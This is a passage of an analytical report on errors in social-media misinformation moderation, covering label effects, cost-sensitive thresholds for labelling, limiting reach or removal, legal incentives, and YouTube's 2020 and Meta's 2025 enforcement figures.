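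These numbers allow a rough calculation of how good a labelling system's recall has to be. A FALSE stamp reduced willingness to share a false headline by 13.7 percentage points, and the lack of one increased it by 6.4. Labels therefore reduce the sharing of false posts overall only if:

recall × 13.7 > (1 − recall) × 6.4

That requires a recall of about 32%, close to the one-third that Pennycook and colleagues give. With the smaller effects from their first experiment, the figure is about 21%. Below the required recall, labelling some false posts would make false posts as a whole more believable.

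The calculation assumes that the effect stays the same size when labels are rare, and it probably doesn't. Participants in the second experiment were told that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines. TikTok rarely uses its unverified label, so most users probably see it too seldom to conclude anything from its absence. The effect is more likely to matter where labels are common but recall is poor, perhaps on a single subject such as an election.

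A late label has the same effect as a missing one until it arrives. Pennycook and colleagues cite a leaked 2017 email indicating that Facebook took more than three days to add its warning after fact-checkers disputed a story.

### True claims with a warning

Researchers have studied wrong labels less than correct ones, but one experiment tested them with an AI fact-checker. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw a verdict on each headline from ChatGPT 3.5. The model judged 18 of the 20 false headlines to be false and was unsure about the other two. It did much worse on the true headlines, judging 3 true and 4 false and giving no clear answer on the other 13.

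People who saw the model's fact-checks were 12.75 percentage points less likely to believe the four true headlines it called false than people who saw no fact-checks. Overall, the AI verdicts did not help people tell true headlines from false ones. Human-written fact-checks did, widening the gap between the proportions of true and false headlines that people believed by 18 percentage points, mostly by increasing belief in the true ones. But the researchers tested the human fact-checks a year later, and they also described the publisher as trustworthy or unreliable, so the comparison isn't entirely fair to the model.

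The result for wrong verdicts depends on only four headlines. The model was also an early one without web search, so its error rate is a poor guide to current systems. Readers' reactions to a wrong verdict are less likely to have changed. Better systems should mislabel fewer true claims, but people may well believe the wrong labels that remain.

When ChatGPT was unsure about a false headline, belief in it rose by 9 points and willingness to share it by almost 10. This seems to conflict with TikTok's test, in which a label about uncertainty reduced sharing. The wording may explain the difference, since ChatGPT's uncertain answers often began by calling the claim possible, while TikTok asks viewers whether they are sure they want to share. The ChatGPT result also comes from just two headlines.

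A wrong warning can also make people trust and remember accurate information less after they have taken it in, which psychologists call the tainted truth effect. In an April 2017 experiment, 434 American adults watched a four-minute video of speeches in Congress and then read a news article about them. Some read an entirely accurate article and were then warned that parts of it were inaccurate. They found the article less credible than people who saw no warning did, and their memory of the video was about 8 percentage points worse on one set of nine questions. On the other eleven questions, the difference was about 5 points, small enough to be due to chance.

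Warned readers of the accurate article still remembered more than people who had read a vague article without the details, so the warning removed only part of the benefit of accurate reporting. The experiment is also only loosely comparable to a label on TikTok, because the warning came after the article and did not identify any particular claim, and the experiment mainly tested memory, not belief.

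Even an accurate label can make people doubt a true claim. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that, in a representative sample of British adults, the half who were told that AI had generated a text rated it as less accurate than the others did. In the second half of 2025, creators and automated systems on TikTok labeled about 32.5 million videos in the EU as AI-generated. If some of those videos were real footage, the label may have led viewers to doubt events that happened. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of AI labels on images, cites Hameleers and Marquart's finding that maliciously applied labels can reduce the credibility of authentic content.

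Many wrong labels are less serious. Of 143 English-language TikTok videos that had nothing to do with Covid, 23% carried a Covid label, probably because of their hashtags. A vaccine banner on a dance video misleads nobody, but people who see enough irrelevant banners may stop reading banners altogether.

None of these experiments followed people after they learned that a label was wrong, so estimates of the damage to trust in later labels still rest mostly on reasoning. Martel and Rand's pooled results provide indirect evidence that a few visible mistakes probably won't make labels useless, since labels seem to work even on people who distrust fact-checkers. This also means that a wrong label can probably mislead sceptics.

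### What creators lose

There is much less evidence about harm to creators than about harm to viewers. In the second half of 2025, EU users appealed against 62,111 removals under TikTok's misinformation policy, and TikTok reversed 45,307 of them. The figures don't show how long the videos were offline, or how many views and how much income their creators lost.

Restoring a video may not repair the damage. Interest in a news event can disappear before the platform decides the appeal, so the restored video may find few viewers even though the platform records the mistake as corrected.

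Milder interventions can also do harm. TikTok removes videos with its unverified label from the For You feed, and Gizmodo reported that creators could not appeal the label when it was introduced in 2021. Meta penalizes the whole account for repeatedly sharing false content, so a few wrong ratings can affect videos that no fact-checker has questioned.

Some creators are probably better able than others to get a mistake corrected. Scientist Mel got her stream back because of attention on Twitter, which a creator with forty followers would have been less likely to attract.

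Self-censorship is the hardest loss to measure. A doctor who loses a video for quoting a myth might stop quoting myths, which would make corrections harder to follow, or might stop covering the subject. Transparency reports don't include videos that people decided not to make. A researcher could compare how creators' posting changes after a wrongful removal with how it changes over the same weeks for similar creators who had no video removed. Both groups would have to cover the same subject, because a drop in videos about vaccines could also reflect fading public interest.

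### An emergency, a cancer cure and a political claim

Whether a missed or a wrongful intervention does more harm depends on the claim, as three examples show. A platform therefore cannot concentrate on avoiding only one kind of error.

Suppose someone posts a video claiming that a dam has burst above a town. If the claim is false and the platform misses it, people may flee onto crowded roads and tie up emergency lines. But people may stay in the path of the water if the platform suppresses a true warning. Either mistake could kill someone, and in the first hour the platform may have no way of knowing whether the claim is true.

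TikTok says it avoids recommending unverified information about emergencies. This slows real eyewitness warnings as much as hoaxes. The delay matters less if official alerts reach the same people. Wrongly labelling a true warning would do less damage than not recommending it, because people would still see the video. If the label had the same effect as in DeVerna and colleagues' experiment, about 1,300 fewer of every 10,000 viewers would believe the warning. The effect could easily be larger or smaller when people's own homes are at risk.

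Someone who believes a video claiming that a diet cures breast cancer may delay treatment until the cancer is no longer curable. The people most likely to act on the claim may also be the ones looking for it. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026), an audit of breast-cancer misinformation in TikTok search, compared search wordings, including queries for alternative medicine. The wording affected how much misinformation appeared, though part of the gap reflects what was being searched for.

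Wrongly removing a cancer video also does harm, for instance when an oncologist quotes the claim that a diet cures cancer in order to refute it. But patients can usually get the same information from a clinic, and the platform has time to check because the evidence on a diet doesn't change within the hour. For a single video, missing the false cure is usually the worse mistake. Wrongful removal could become the worse one if a system kept removing oncologists' corrections, because searches would then return mostly videos from people selling the diet.

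A wrongful intervention is often worse than a missed one when the claim is politically disputed, such as whether a tax cut raised unemployment. Economists may disagree, and opponents can reply in public. A platform that suppresses one side takes part in the argument, and if its mistakes mostly affect one party, it cannot undo their effect after the election.

The benefit of a correct label is also less certain in politics. Blanchar and Norris (2024) tested Twitter's "disputed" tag on Donald Trump's false claims of fraud in the 2020 election, about which many people already had firm views. The tags had little effect on Biden voters, who hardly believed the claims anyway, and could backfire among Trump supporters, as PsyPost reported. The researchers recruited participants online, and the results may not apply outside that election.

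Pennycook and colleagues, however, found that warnings worked better on false headlines that suited a participant's politics than on those that didn't. *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025) reports the same pattern, and adds that corrections from fact-checkers on the opposite side were particularly effective among conservatives. Familiarity may explain the conflicting results. Many of the headlines in Pennycook and colleagues' experiments were fabricated stories that participants may never have seen, whereas Trump's supporters had heard the fraud claims for months.

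Political claims also differ from one another. A false announcement that polling stations have closed early is easy to check, and it does its damage before they actually close. Its consequences are more like the dam hoax's than the tax argument's, so a platform that applies one threshold to all political misinformation would treat very different risks as equal.

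## Setting the threshold for a label, a limit on reach or a removal

Once a platform has decided how bad each kind of error would be, it can calculate how sure it needs to be before it acts. The method comes from cost-sensitive learning, a branch of machine learning for decisions in which one mistake is worse than the other. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the dispute is about which numbers to use.

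### The basic rule

Let *p* be the probability that a video breaks the rule. If the platform acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, and the mistake costs C_FP, the cost of a false positive. If it leaves the video alone, it is wrong with probability *p*, and the mistake costs C_FN, the cost of a false negative. Acting has the lower expected cost when (1 − *p*) × C_FP is less than *p* × C_FN, which rearranges to:

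act when *p* > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

Ling and Sheng (2008) set out this derivation in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, drawing on earlier work by Charles Elkan. The threshold is 50% if the two errors are equally bad, 80% if a wrongful removal is four times as bad as a miss, and 20% if a miss is four times as bad as a wrongful removal. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives an example of when a threshold below 50% makes sense. A bank can sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because it loses far more by paying out on a fraud than by annoying a customer.

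The formula also works in reverse, so any threshold implies how bad a wrongful intervention is relative to a miss. Feerst, in *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation*, imagines a platform that automatically blocks an image when its model is more than 95% confident that the image shows a nipple. If the only alternative is to leave the image up, the platform is implicitly treating a wrongful block as 19 times as bad as a miss.

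The threshold rule assumes that the scores are calibrated, so that 70% of the videos with a score of 0.7 break the content rule. It also assumes that someone can put the harm from wrongful and missed interventions on the same scale, and that correct decisions do no harm.

To relax the last assumption, Ling and Sheng subtract the harm of each correct decision from the harm of the corresponding error. If a wrongful removal does 10 units of harm and a miss does 5, the threshold is 67%. If a correct removal still leaves 1 unit of harm, because some people saw the video first, removing it prevents only 4 units and the threshold rises to 71%. Elkan warns against measuring harms from different baselines. For example, counting the 5 units twice, as a penalty for missing the video and as a reward for removing it, would wrongly lower the threshold from 67% to 50%.

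### Choosing among three actions

A platform can also label a video or limit its reach, so it has to compare several actions. The simplest way is to measure each one against leaving the video alone. If a violation would do harm *H*, an action prevents a share *r* of that harm, and using it on an innocent video costs *k*, then:

expected net benefit = *p* × *r* × *H* − (1 − *p*) × *k*

The following example uses invented values and sets *H* at 5. The last four columns give the expected net benefit at different probabilities of a violation.

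| Action | *r* | *k* | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0.3 | 1 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Limit on reach | 0.7 | 4 | −1.75 | −0.25 | 1.25 | 2.75 |
| Removal | 1 | 10 | −5.50 | −2.50 | 0.50 | 3.50 |

The platform does best to take no action below 40%, label the video between 40% and 60%, limit its reach between 60% and 80%, and remove it above 80%.

Removal is better than doing nothing once the probability that the video breaks the rule reaches 67%, but limiting its reach is better still up to 80%. Moving from a limit on reach to removal prevents another 1.5 units of harm if the video breaks the rule and causes another 6 if it doesn't, so the basic formula gives a threshold of 6 ÷ (6 + 1.5), or 80%. Milder options therefore make removal rarer, but the platform also starts to intervene at 40% instead of 67%.

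An action that prevents too little harm may never be the best choice. If a label prevented only 10% of the harm, it would not be worth using below 67%, and at that point a limit on reach would be better. The value of 0.3 is not far from the 24% fall in sharing in TikTok's test of its "unverified" prompt, although a fall in sharing is not the same as a fall in harm.

The example also assumes that all three actions enforce the same rule. Where each action has its own rule, as on TikTok, the system needs a separate probability for each rule.

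### When to ask a person

A human check costs money and takes time, but it can prevent either kind of error. It is worth paying for when it costs less than the expected loss from the best automatic choice, measured against a perfect reviewer who removes every violation and leaves every other video alone.

In the example, a perfect reviewer gains 5 units for each violation, or 5 × *p* on average. When *p* is 60%, that is 3 units, while the best automatic action gains 0.5, so the expected loss is 2.5, its maximum. The loss falls to 1.5 at 30%, where the platform would otherwise do nothing, and at 85%, where it would remove the video. If each human check subtracts 1.5 units, the platform should send videos with *p* between 30% and 85% to a person.

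That range includes every video that would otherwise have received an automatic label or limit on reach. Those actions are still useful while a video waits for review, or when there are too many videos to check. A platform with fewer reviewers has to count each check as a larger loss, because checking one video leaves another unchecked. If a check counts as a loss of 2.2 units, the range shrinks to between 48% and 72%.

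Real reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly clear one violation in ten and wrongly remove one innocent video in ten, a check that costs 1.5 units is worthwhile only between 50% and 75%.

The number of people likely to see a video also affects whether a check is worthwhile. Suppose the costs in the example are for a video with 10,000 expected views, and that all of them except the cost of a check grow in proportion to views. At a million views, those costs are 100 times as large. The thresholds for a label, a limit on reach and a removal stay the same because, as Elkan points out, multiplying all the costs by the same number only changes the unit of account. But a check still costs 1.5 units, so it is worthwhile for any video with a probability between 0.3% and 99.85%. At 1,000 views it is never worthwhile. This supports TikTok's practice of reviewing a video again if it becomes popular,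 provided that many of the views are still to come.

The thresholds change with views if some costs grow with views and others don't. A strike against an account may hurt a creator equally whether the video had a hundred viewers or a million. Suppose that a wrongful removal costs 2 units for the strike plus 1 unit for every 10,000 views, and a miss costs 1 unit for every 10,000 views. The threshold for removing a video rather than doing nothing is then 75% at 10,000 views and 55% at 100,000. On these numbers, small creators should get more benefit of the doubt.

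### What a miscalibrated score does

Correct thresholds still produce bad decisions if the scores are wrong. If a system gives 1,000 videos a score of 0.9 but only 600 of them break the rule, removing them all results in 400 wrongful removals instead of the 100 expected from the score. In the units of the example, each removal loses 1 on average instead of gaining 3.5. Scores can also be too low. If 70% of the videos with a score of 0.3 break the rule, the platform leaves them alone when it should have limited their reach.

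A platform can correct for this without rebuilding its model. It checks a sample of videos at each score, finds the score at which 80% of them are violations, and makes that the cut-off for removal. Ling and Sheng describe a similar method that uses the training examples to search for the best cut-off and requires only that the system rank videos in the right order. According to the guide to scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, developers can calculate the threshold directly from the costs only if the model is calibrated and the data are representative and plentiful.

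Scores also become miscalibrated when prevalence changes. Elkan proved a formula for correcting them, which is simplest to write in odds:

new odds = old odds × (odds of a violation on the platform ÷ odds of a violation in the training data)

If a system trained on equal numbers of false and true videos gives a video a score of 0.9, the odds that it is false are 9 to 1. If only 1% of videos on the platform are false, the odds before scoring are 1 to 99, and the corrected odds are 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%. Without the correction, the platform would remove videos that were 92% likely to be true. The formula assumes that the proportion of false videos has changed since training, but that false and true videos each look the same as they did then.

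### Who decides what an error costs

In March 2020 Facebook banned advertisements for medical face masks, to stop people profiting from the pandemic. Its automated systems then obstructed volunteers who were sewing masks for health workers, while some scammers' advertisements kept running. Douek (2021), in the law review article *Governing Online Speech*, uses the case to argue that people will always be able to find examples of both errors on a large platform. She thinks critics of moderation should more often ask how many errors are acceptable and which kind the platform should prefer.

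Douek uses "posts-as-trumps" for the older view that each post should be judged on its own and that the speaker's right to publish outweighs almost everything else. She argues that two principles, proportionality and probability, have replaced it. Proportionality means weighing speech against other interests, such as safety, and choosing the least restrictive action that works. Probability means accepting that any system will get some decisions wrong at the scale of a large platform.

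Platforms already make these choices in private. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, has described how its staff tested draft rules on random samples of posts to see how many false positives they would cause. Douek wants platforms to publish their error rates and defend the choices behind them. She also recognises that a platform can excuse its failures by saying that errors are inevitable. In 2020 Mark Zuckerberg blamed an "operational mistake" for Facebook's failure to remove a militia page that had called for people to bring weapons to a protest in Kenosha, Wisconsin. It later emerged that users had reported the page's event 455 times.

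She declines to propose a formula for balancing these interests. One reason to doubt such formulas is that the costs may have no common scale. The US Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia compared balancing unlike interests to asking whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. This is a serious objection to claims of precision, and the units in the example above are invented. But a platform still has to choose a threshold, and any threshold implies a ratio of costs. If the platform writes that ratio down, other people can at least challenge it.

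There is less agreement on who should choose the ratio. Platforms have a commercial interest in the result, and Douek doubts that they are competent to weigh public health or morals for users around the world. She doesn't think governments can do the job either, because they are too slow and constitutions limit their control over lawful speech. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that content policies are protected speech and that government regulation generally makes them harder to apply consistently.

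Another option is to let a service's users set their own thresholds. Cloudflare, an internet services company, offers websites a tool that looks for known images of child sexual abuse, and lets each one choose the threshold for a match. Cloudflare reasoned that false alarms could waste investigators' time and that websites differ in how much risk they face. This would be harder on a video platform, where one user's lax setting could let through a false claim that harms someone else.

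The cost ratio may also be set through the training data, where an inspector who looked only at the threshold would miss it. Elkan proved that a developer can, in principle, leave the threshold at 50% and give innocent examples more weight in training. Quadrupling their weight has the same effect as raising the threshold to 80%. Facebook's engineers may have done something similar. According to Techdirt's *Facebook AI Moderation Continues To Suck Because Moderation At Scale Is Impossible*, company insiders told the Wall Street Journal that engineers had become more likely to train models to avoid false positives, which let more hate speech through.

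*Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) describes a method, developed at Facebook, for checking whether a system avoids the errors it should. The paper treats the choice of which errors to avoid as a matter of values, and whether the system avoids them as a matter of measurement. The method tests the second by measuring what share of the items scoring right at the cut-off are real violations. If 80% of the English videos at the cut-off break the rule but only 50% of the Romanian ones do, the system is treating a wrongful removal as four times as bad as a miss in English, but as equally bad in Romanian.

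This test works only if people agree on what counts as a violation. Feerst warns against mistaking disagreement about a rule for inaccuracy. If 60 out of 100 reviewers think a video breaks the rule, a system trained on their answers may give it a score of 0.6. That score reflects disagreement about the rule, though it looks like uncertainty about the facts, and neither more evidence nor one more reviewer would change it.

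### Whether wrongful suppression should count for more

Many people think that silencing someone wrongly is worse than missing a violation. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone stated a similar principle for criminal law when he wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful intervention is therefore treated as ten times as bad as a missed one, the system should intervene only when the probability of a violation is above 10 ÷ 11, or about 91%.

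American law on free speech leans the same way. In *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), California veterans had lost a tax exemption because they refused to swear that they did not advocate overthrowing the government. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the state had to prove that they had engaged in criminal speech. Schauer (1978), in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, drew the general lesson that the law should shift the risk of error away from speech. The First Amendment does not restrict private platforms as it does state governments, so *Speiser* is only an analogy here.

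*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) treats every false positive as a violation of an individual's freedom of expression, and precision as a measure of how well a system respects that right.

The analogy with criminal trials has weaknesses. A platform can restore a video, although perhaps too late to matter, whereas nobody can give back years in prison. A missed video also keeps gaining viewers. But a court hears each case separately, while a platform makes millions of decisions with little scrutiny. Even with calibrated scores, up to 9% of removals could be wrong at a 91% threshold. That would be almost 9 million of TikTok's automated removals in the EU in the first half of 2026.

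It is also unclear whether the ratio should apply to costs or to the number of errors. The classifier in the opening example made 99 wrongful interventions and missed 10 violations, nearly the reverse of Blackstone's ratio. *Beyond Hate* (2026), a study of systems that detect hateful content, uses a third measure, the share of violations missed minus the share of innocent items flagged. A positive result counts as under-moderation, and the same classifier would score 9 percentage points (10% minus 1%). A system can therefore look too lenient on this measure even when most of its interventions are wrong.

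The speech-protective view is easier to defend when it applies mainly to removal. Douek notes that labels fit the tradition of answering false speech with more speech, and that a limit on reach doesn't stop anyone from posting. If a wrongful removal does 50 units of harm in the three-action example, ten times as much as a miss, the removal threshold rises from 80% to about 97%. The thresholds for a label and a limit on reach don't change.

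People who prioritize preventing harm start with the victims of a missed video, many of whom never chose to watch it. If *H* is 50 instead of 5 and the other values stay the same, the platform should label a video above 6%, limit its reach above 13% and remove it above 29%. Many of the removals would probably be wrongful. That may be reasonable for a claim that could kill people, but only if the estimate of harm is sound.

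The estimate is often unreliable, because a false video may not change what anyone does. *Is It Better to Be Safe than Sorry* discusses the same problem in free speech law, such as whether publishing bomb-making instructions makes bombings more likely. *H* should therefore be the harm that would follow if someone acted on the video, multiplied by the chance that the video causes them to. A severe harm that is very unlikely may justify only a label.

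Blocking messages that encourage false beliefs can make things worse if the audience cannot see the moderator's policy and may not trust it, according to a model by the economists Kominers and Shapiro. In the model, such a moderator can be sure of improving matters only by blocking information that enables harmful acts. This suggests a stronger case for removing instructions for making a poison than for removing a false claim about who used one, at least on a platform that doesn't explain its decisions.

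### The burst dam

An unfolding emergency is a hard test for each of these views. In the case of the burst-dam video, either error could lead to deaths. Suppose that in the first hour the platform thinks the claim is 50% likely to be false.

A platform that strictly applied Blackstone's ratio would keep a video online even if its claim were 90% likely to be false. That standard is hard to defend, because the ratio comes from criminal law, where punishing an innocent person is much worse than letting a guilty one go.

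Trying to prevent harm also leads to a bad decision if the platform counts only the harm that false videos do. With *H* at 50 and the other costs at their ordinary values, the platform would remove the video despite a 50% chance that it is a genuine warning. Its staff would also have to count the harm of suppressing a true warning. If that makes every cost ten times its ordinary value, the original thresholds return and the best automatic action at 50% is a label.

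The larger stakes do change the value of a check. At 50%, the expected loss is now 22.5 units from a label and 1.5 from a check, so the platform should call the dam's operator or the local authorities immediately. It still has to decide how to treat the video while it waits for an answer. TikTok's policy of not recommending unverified emergency videos is better than a label at 50% only if the loss from wrongly limiting the reach of a true warning is less than 30 units, instead of the example's 40. Official alerts might reduce the loss that far.

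The system's score is also least reliable at such a moment. If the share of false videos about the dam jumps from 1% to 10%, Elkan's formula turns a score of 0.5 into a 92% probability that the video is false. The platform won't know the new share until someone checks a sample, so it might do better to ignore the score at first and treat every video about the dam as unverified.

Douek's approach doesn't determine which threshold to use, but it affects how the platform prepares. Her main example is the start of the Covid pandemic, when platforms sent their moderators home and relied more on automation. Facebook, Twitter and YouTube announced that they expected more mistakes. They could have cut back on automated moderation too and accepted more misses, but Douek thinks this would have left their services full of spam and dangerous falsehoods. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights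 group that usually criticises automated moderation, accepted the decision and credited the platforms for their openness, but urged them to make the change temporary.

A platform has time for that kind of public argument during a pandemic, but not in the first hour after a dam bursts. To follow Douek's advice, it would have to publish its emergency policy in advance and report its errors afterwards. It would also need a plan for when the authorities are wrong or out of date. Facebook didn't relax its ban on mask advertisements until June 2020, shortly after the World Health Organization changed its guidance and well after many experts had begun recommending masks.

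### How the law shifts the threshold

A platform acts on its own losses, which may be very different from those of viewers and creators. It gains very little from keeping any one video online, so a modest legal risk can outweigh the interests of the person who posted it. Suppose a wrongful removal costs the platform 1 unit in lost goodwill and a miss costs it 9 in expected fines. It will then remove any video with at least a 10% chance of warranting removal, and nine out of ten videos right at that threshold will be removed wrongly.

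Several laws have penalised platforms for leaving content up. Germany's Network Enforcement Act, as Douek described it in 2021, gave platforms 24 hours to remove "manifestly unlawful" content and seven days to remove other illegal content. Australia required platforms to remove "abhorrent violent material" expeditiously, and the European Commission proposed that they remove terrorist content within one hour of an official order. These rules target illegal content, and most misinformation is legal, but they show how removal duties work. Short deadlines make human review harder, so platforms decide more of the uncertain cases automatically.

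A duty to remove content can also make the milder actions pointless. Suppose the platform in the three-action example also faces an expected fine of 15 units for each violation it doesn't remove. It should then do nothing below 33% and remove everything above that. It would never use a label or a limit on reach, because neither avoids the fine.

Other laws penalise taking content down. In 2021 Florida set fines of up to $250,000 a day for platforms that banned candidates for statewide office, and Texas allowed users to sue large platforms that removed posts for the viewpoint they expressed. Both laws faced constitutional challenges, and in 2024 the US Supreme Court sent the cases back to lower courts. A platform that expects a wrongful removal to cost it nine times as much as a miss has a removal threshold of 90%, so it would leave up many videos that probably broke its rules. The Texas law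 could also discourage correct removals if a platform feared being sued over any decision that touched on politics.

Some laws guard against both missed and wrongful interventions. The EU's copyright directive of 2019 requires large sharing platforms to make their best efforts to keep out works that rights holders have identified, but this must not block lawful uploads such as parodies. The DSA requires platforms to have due regard to users' freedom of expression when they enforce their own rules. If regulators enforce both sides equally, duties like these can bring a platform's losses from each kind of error closer to society's. But a regulator may find it easier to identify a harmful video that is still online than a harmless one that has been removed.

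*Improving Section 230, Preserving Democracy and Protecting Free Speech* (2023) proposes judging platforms on their error rates rather than on individual mistakes. Inspectors would check random samples of the content that a platform amplifies, and the highest error rate allowed might be 1% for Facebook and 5% for a start-up. A platform above that rate would pay more than the advertising revenue it earned by amplifying the false content. The original post could stay online, so the penalty would encourage platforms to limit reach rather than remove posts.

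This would remove the incentive to take down every doubtful video for fear of a single fine. But if the limit applied to all decisions together, a platform on which 1% of videos were violations could meet a 1% limit by never acting. The law would need separate limits for missed violations and for actions against innocent videos, and whoever set them would be deciding how much each kind of error matters.

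## What happened when platforms shifted the balance

Two large platforms have changed how readily they act against content and published figures from before and after. YouTube removed far more videos in the spring of 2020, while Meta set out in January 2025 to act less often and make fewer mistakes. Meta also replaced its American fact-checkers with community notes, a system developed by X. If the reasoning about thresholds is right, YouTube should have caught more violations and wrongly removed more videos, and Meta should have done less of both. Staffing, rules and measurement methods changed at the same time, so neither change was a controlled experiment.

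### YouTube in the spring of 2020

YouTube's software normally sends suspect videos to human reviewers, who clear millions of them every quarter. When the pandemic kept many reviewers at home, YouTube let the software remove more videos on its own instead of limiting removals to what the remaining staff had time to check. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company made this choice knowing it would remove some videos that broke no rules. It accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, and removals of suspected violations in those areas more than tripled.

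The first full quarter under this policy was April to June 2020. The table combines figures from the BBC's *YouTube video removals doubled during lockdown* (2020), Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (2020) and, for views, Google's transparency report.

| | January to March | April to June |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removals appealed | 165,941 | 325,439 |
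| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | about 161,000 |
| Overturn rate | 25% | 50% |
| Share of views that went to rule-breaking videos | 0.17–0.20% | 0.18–0.21% |

Creators appealed a similar share of removals in both quarters, a little under 3%, but won twice as often in the second. Appeals rose by about 159,000 and reinstatements by about 120,000. If nothing else changed, about 75% of the extra appeals succeeded, compared with about 25% of the earlier ones. This fits the theory, because with a lower threshold the system also removes videos that it is less sure about.

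However, YouTube also assigned more staff to appeals. It stopped giving strikes for most videos that no person had reviewed, so creators had less reason to appeal. Some of the appeals concerned removals from the previous quarter. The reinstated videos were 1.4% of all removals, but that is not an error rate, since most creators never appealed.

The benefit is less clear, because the share of views that went to rule-breaking videos did not fall even though removals nearly doubled. One reason is that three quarters of the removed videos had ten views or fewer. Those videos had at most about 86 million views in total, very few for a service as large as YouTube. Early removal may have prevented many later views, and without it the share might have risen. Lockdown also changed what people uploaded and watched, so the figures can't show whether the extra removals helped.

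Facebook faced the same staffing problem as YouTube, but its removals of suicide-related content fell by 79% in the same quarter, and its removals of child sexual abuse material fell by almost half, according to figures from Protocol that Tubefilter repeated. These falls suggest that Facebook missed many more violations, but nobody appeals against a missed violation, so Facebook's data have no equivalent of YouTube's reinstatements.

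YouTube began bringing human reviewers back in September 2020. Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, acknowledged that the machines could not be as precise as humans (Tubefilter, 2020). In a later quarter, YouTube reported 46,372 reinstatements from 369,398 appeals, an overturn rate of 13%.

None of this evidence isolates misinformation. YouTube counted it together with spam and scams until the second quarter of 2022, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. The 2020 totals therefore don't show whether the software handled false claims better or worse than dangerous dares.

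### Meta's fewer and more confident removals

Meta announced in January 2025 that it would concentrate its automated searches on illegal content and severe violations, and rely more on users' reports for milder ones. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company also switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others and sometimes required more than one review before a removal.

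Meta reported that it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States by the end of March. By the next quarter, weekly mistakes had fallen by more than 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

A platform can make fewer mistakes by acting on fewer posts. Suppose it removes 1,000 posts a day, 150 of them wrongly. It then raises its threshold for removal and removes 400 a day, 36 of them wrongly. Mistakes fall by 76% and precision rises from 85% to 91%, but correct removals also fall, from 850 to 364. Meta acted on less content in a range of policy areas in early 2025, which probably explains part of the improvement.

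Precision is a better measure of the quality of removals. Meta estimates it by having people relabel a sample of the content it acted on. Two people may examine the same item, with a third to break a tie, according to Meta's *Precision* (2025). The measure covers most, but not yet all, enforcement actions under Meta's Community Standards. The labellers apply Meta's own rules, so precision doesn't measure whether a rule is too broad or too narrow.

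| Period | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | more than 90% | more than 87% |
| End of June 2026 | about 91% | about 92% |

The first row comes from Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) and the second from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The share of Instagram's removals that were wrongful seems to have fallen from almost 13% to 8%, while Facebook's hardly changed.

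It is less clear how much precision improved after the January announcement. Meta estimated that one or two in every ten actions it took in December 2024 may have been mistakes, excluding those against large spam attacks. Precision rose substantially during 2025 if the true figure was two in ten, but barely changed if it was one in ten. The fall of more than 75% also covers only the United States, whereas the precision figures are global.

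### One removal in ten, or one post in a thousand

Meta said that in the third quarter of 2025 it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all the content people posted, and that about one in ten of its removals was wrong. The figures differ because the first is a share of everything posted and the second is a share of removals.

If Meta removes 50 of every 10,000 posts, five of them wrongly, then wrongful removals are 0.05% of posts and 10% of removals. The first figure is useful to someone deciding whether to post, and the second to someone whose post was removed. But the first can be low even when every removal is wrong. A system that removed only five of every 10,000 posts, all of them wrongly, would also score 0.05%.

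Meta counted more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in that quarter, according to Nightingale in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*. Together, that is more than half a million a day.

Quarterly figures can also hide short failures. In late 2025 a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for what Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) calls "a very brief period". Meta gave no dates or totals. If false positives had exactly doubled for three days, the total for the quarter would have risen by about 3%, even though users would have faced twice the usual risk on those days.

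### What happened to the violations Meta missed

Neither error figure includes violations that Meta left online. The closest measure is prevalence, Meta's estimate of the share of views that go to violating content. Meta said prevalence was largely unchanged in most areas throughout this period. Violent and graphic content on Facebook was a repeated exception.

| Quarter | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
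|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training and workflows, which changed how samples were labelled |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Meta also reported a rise in prevalence in the second quarter of 2025 and attributed it to the changes it had made to reduce wrongful removals. By mid-2026, reported prevalence was about three times as high as before the policy changed. Besides the part Meta attributed to its own changes, some of that increase came from how prevalence was measured and some from events in the world.

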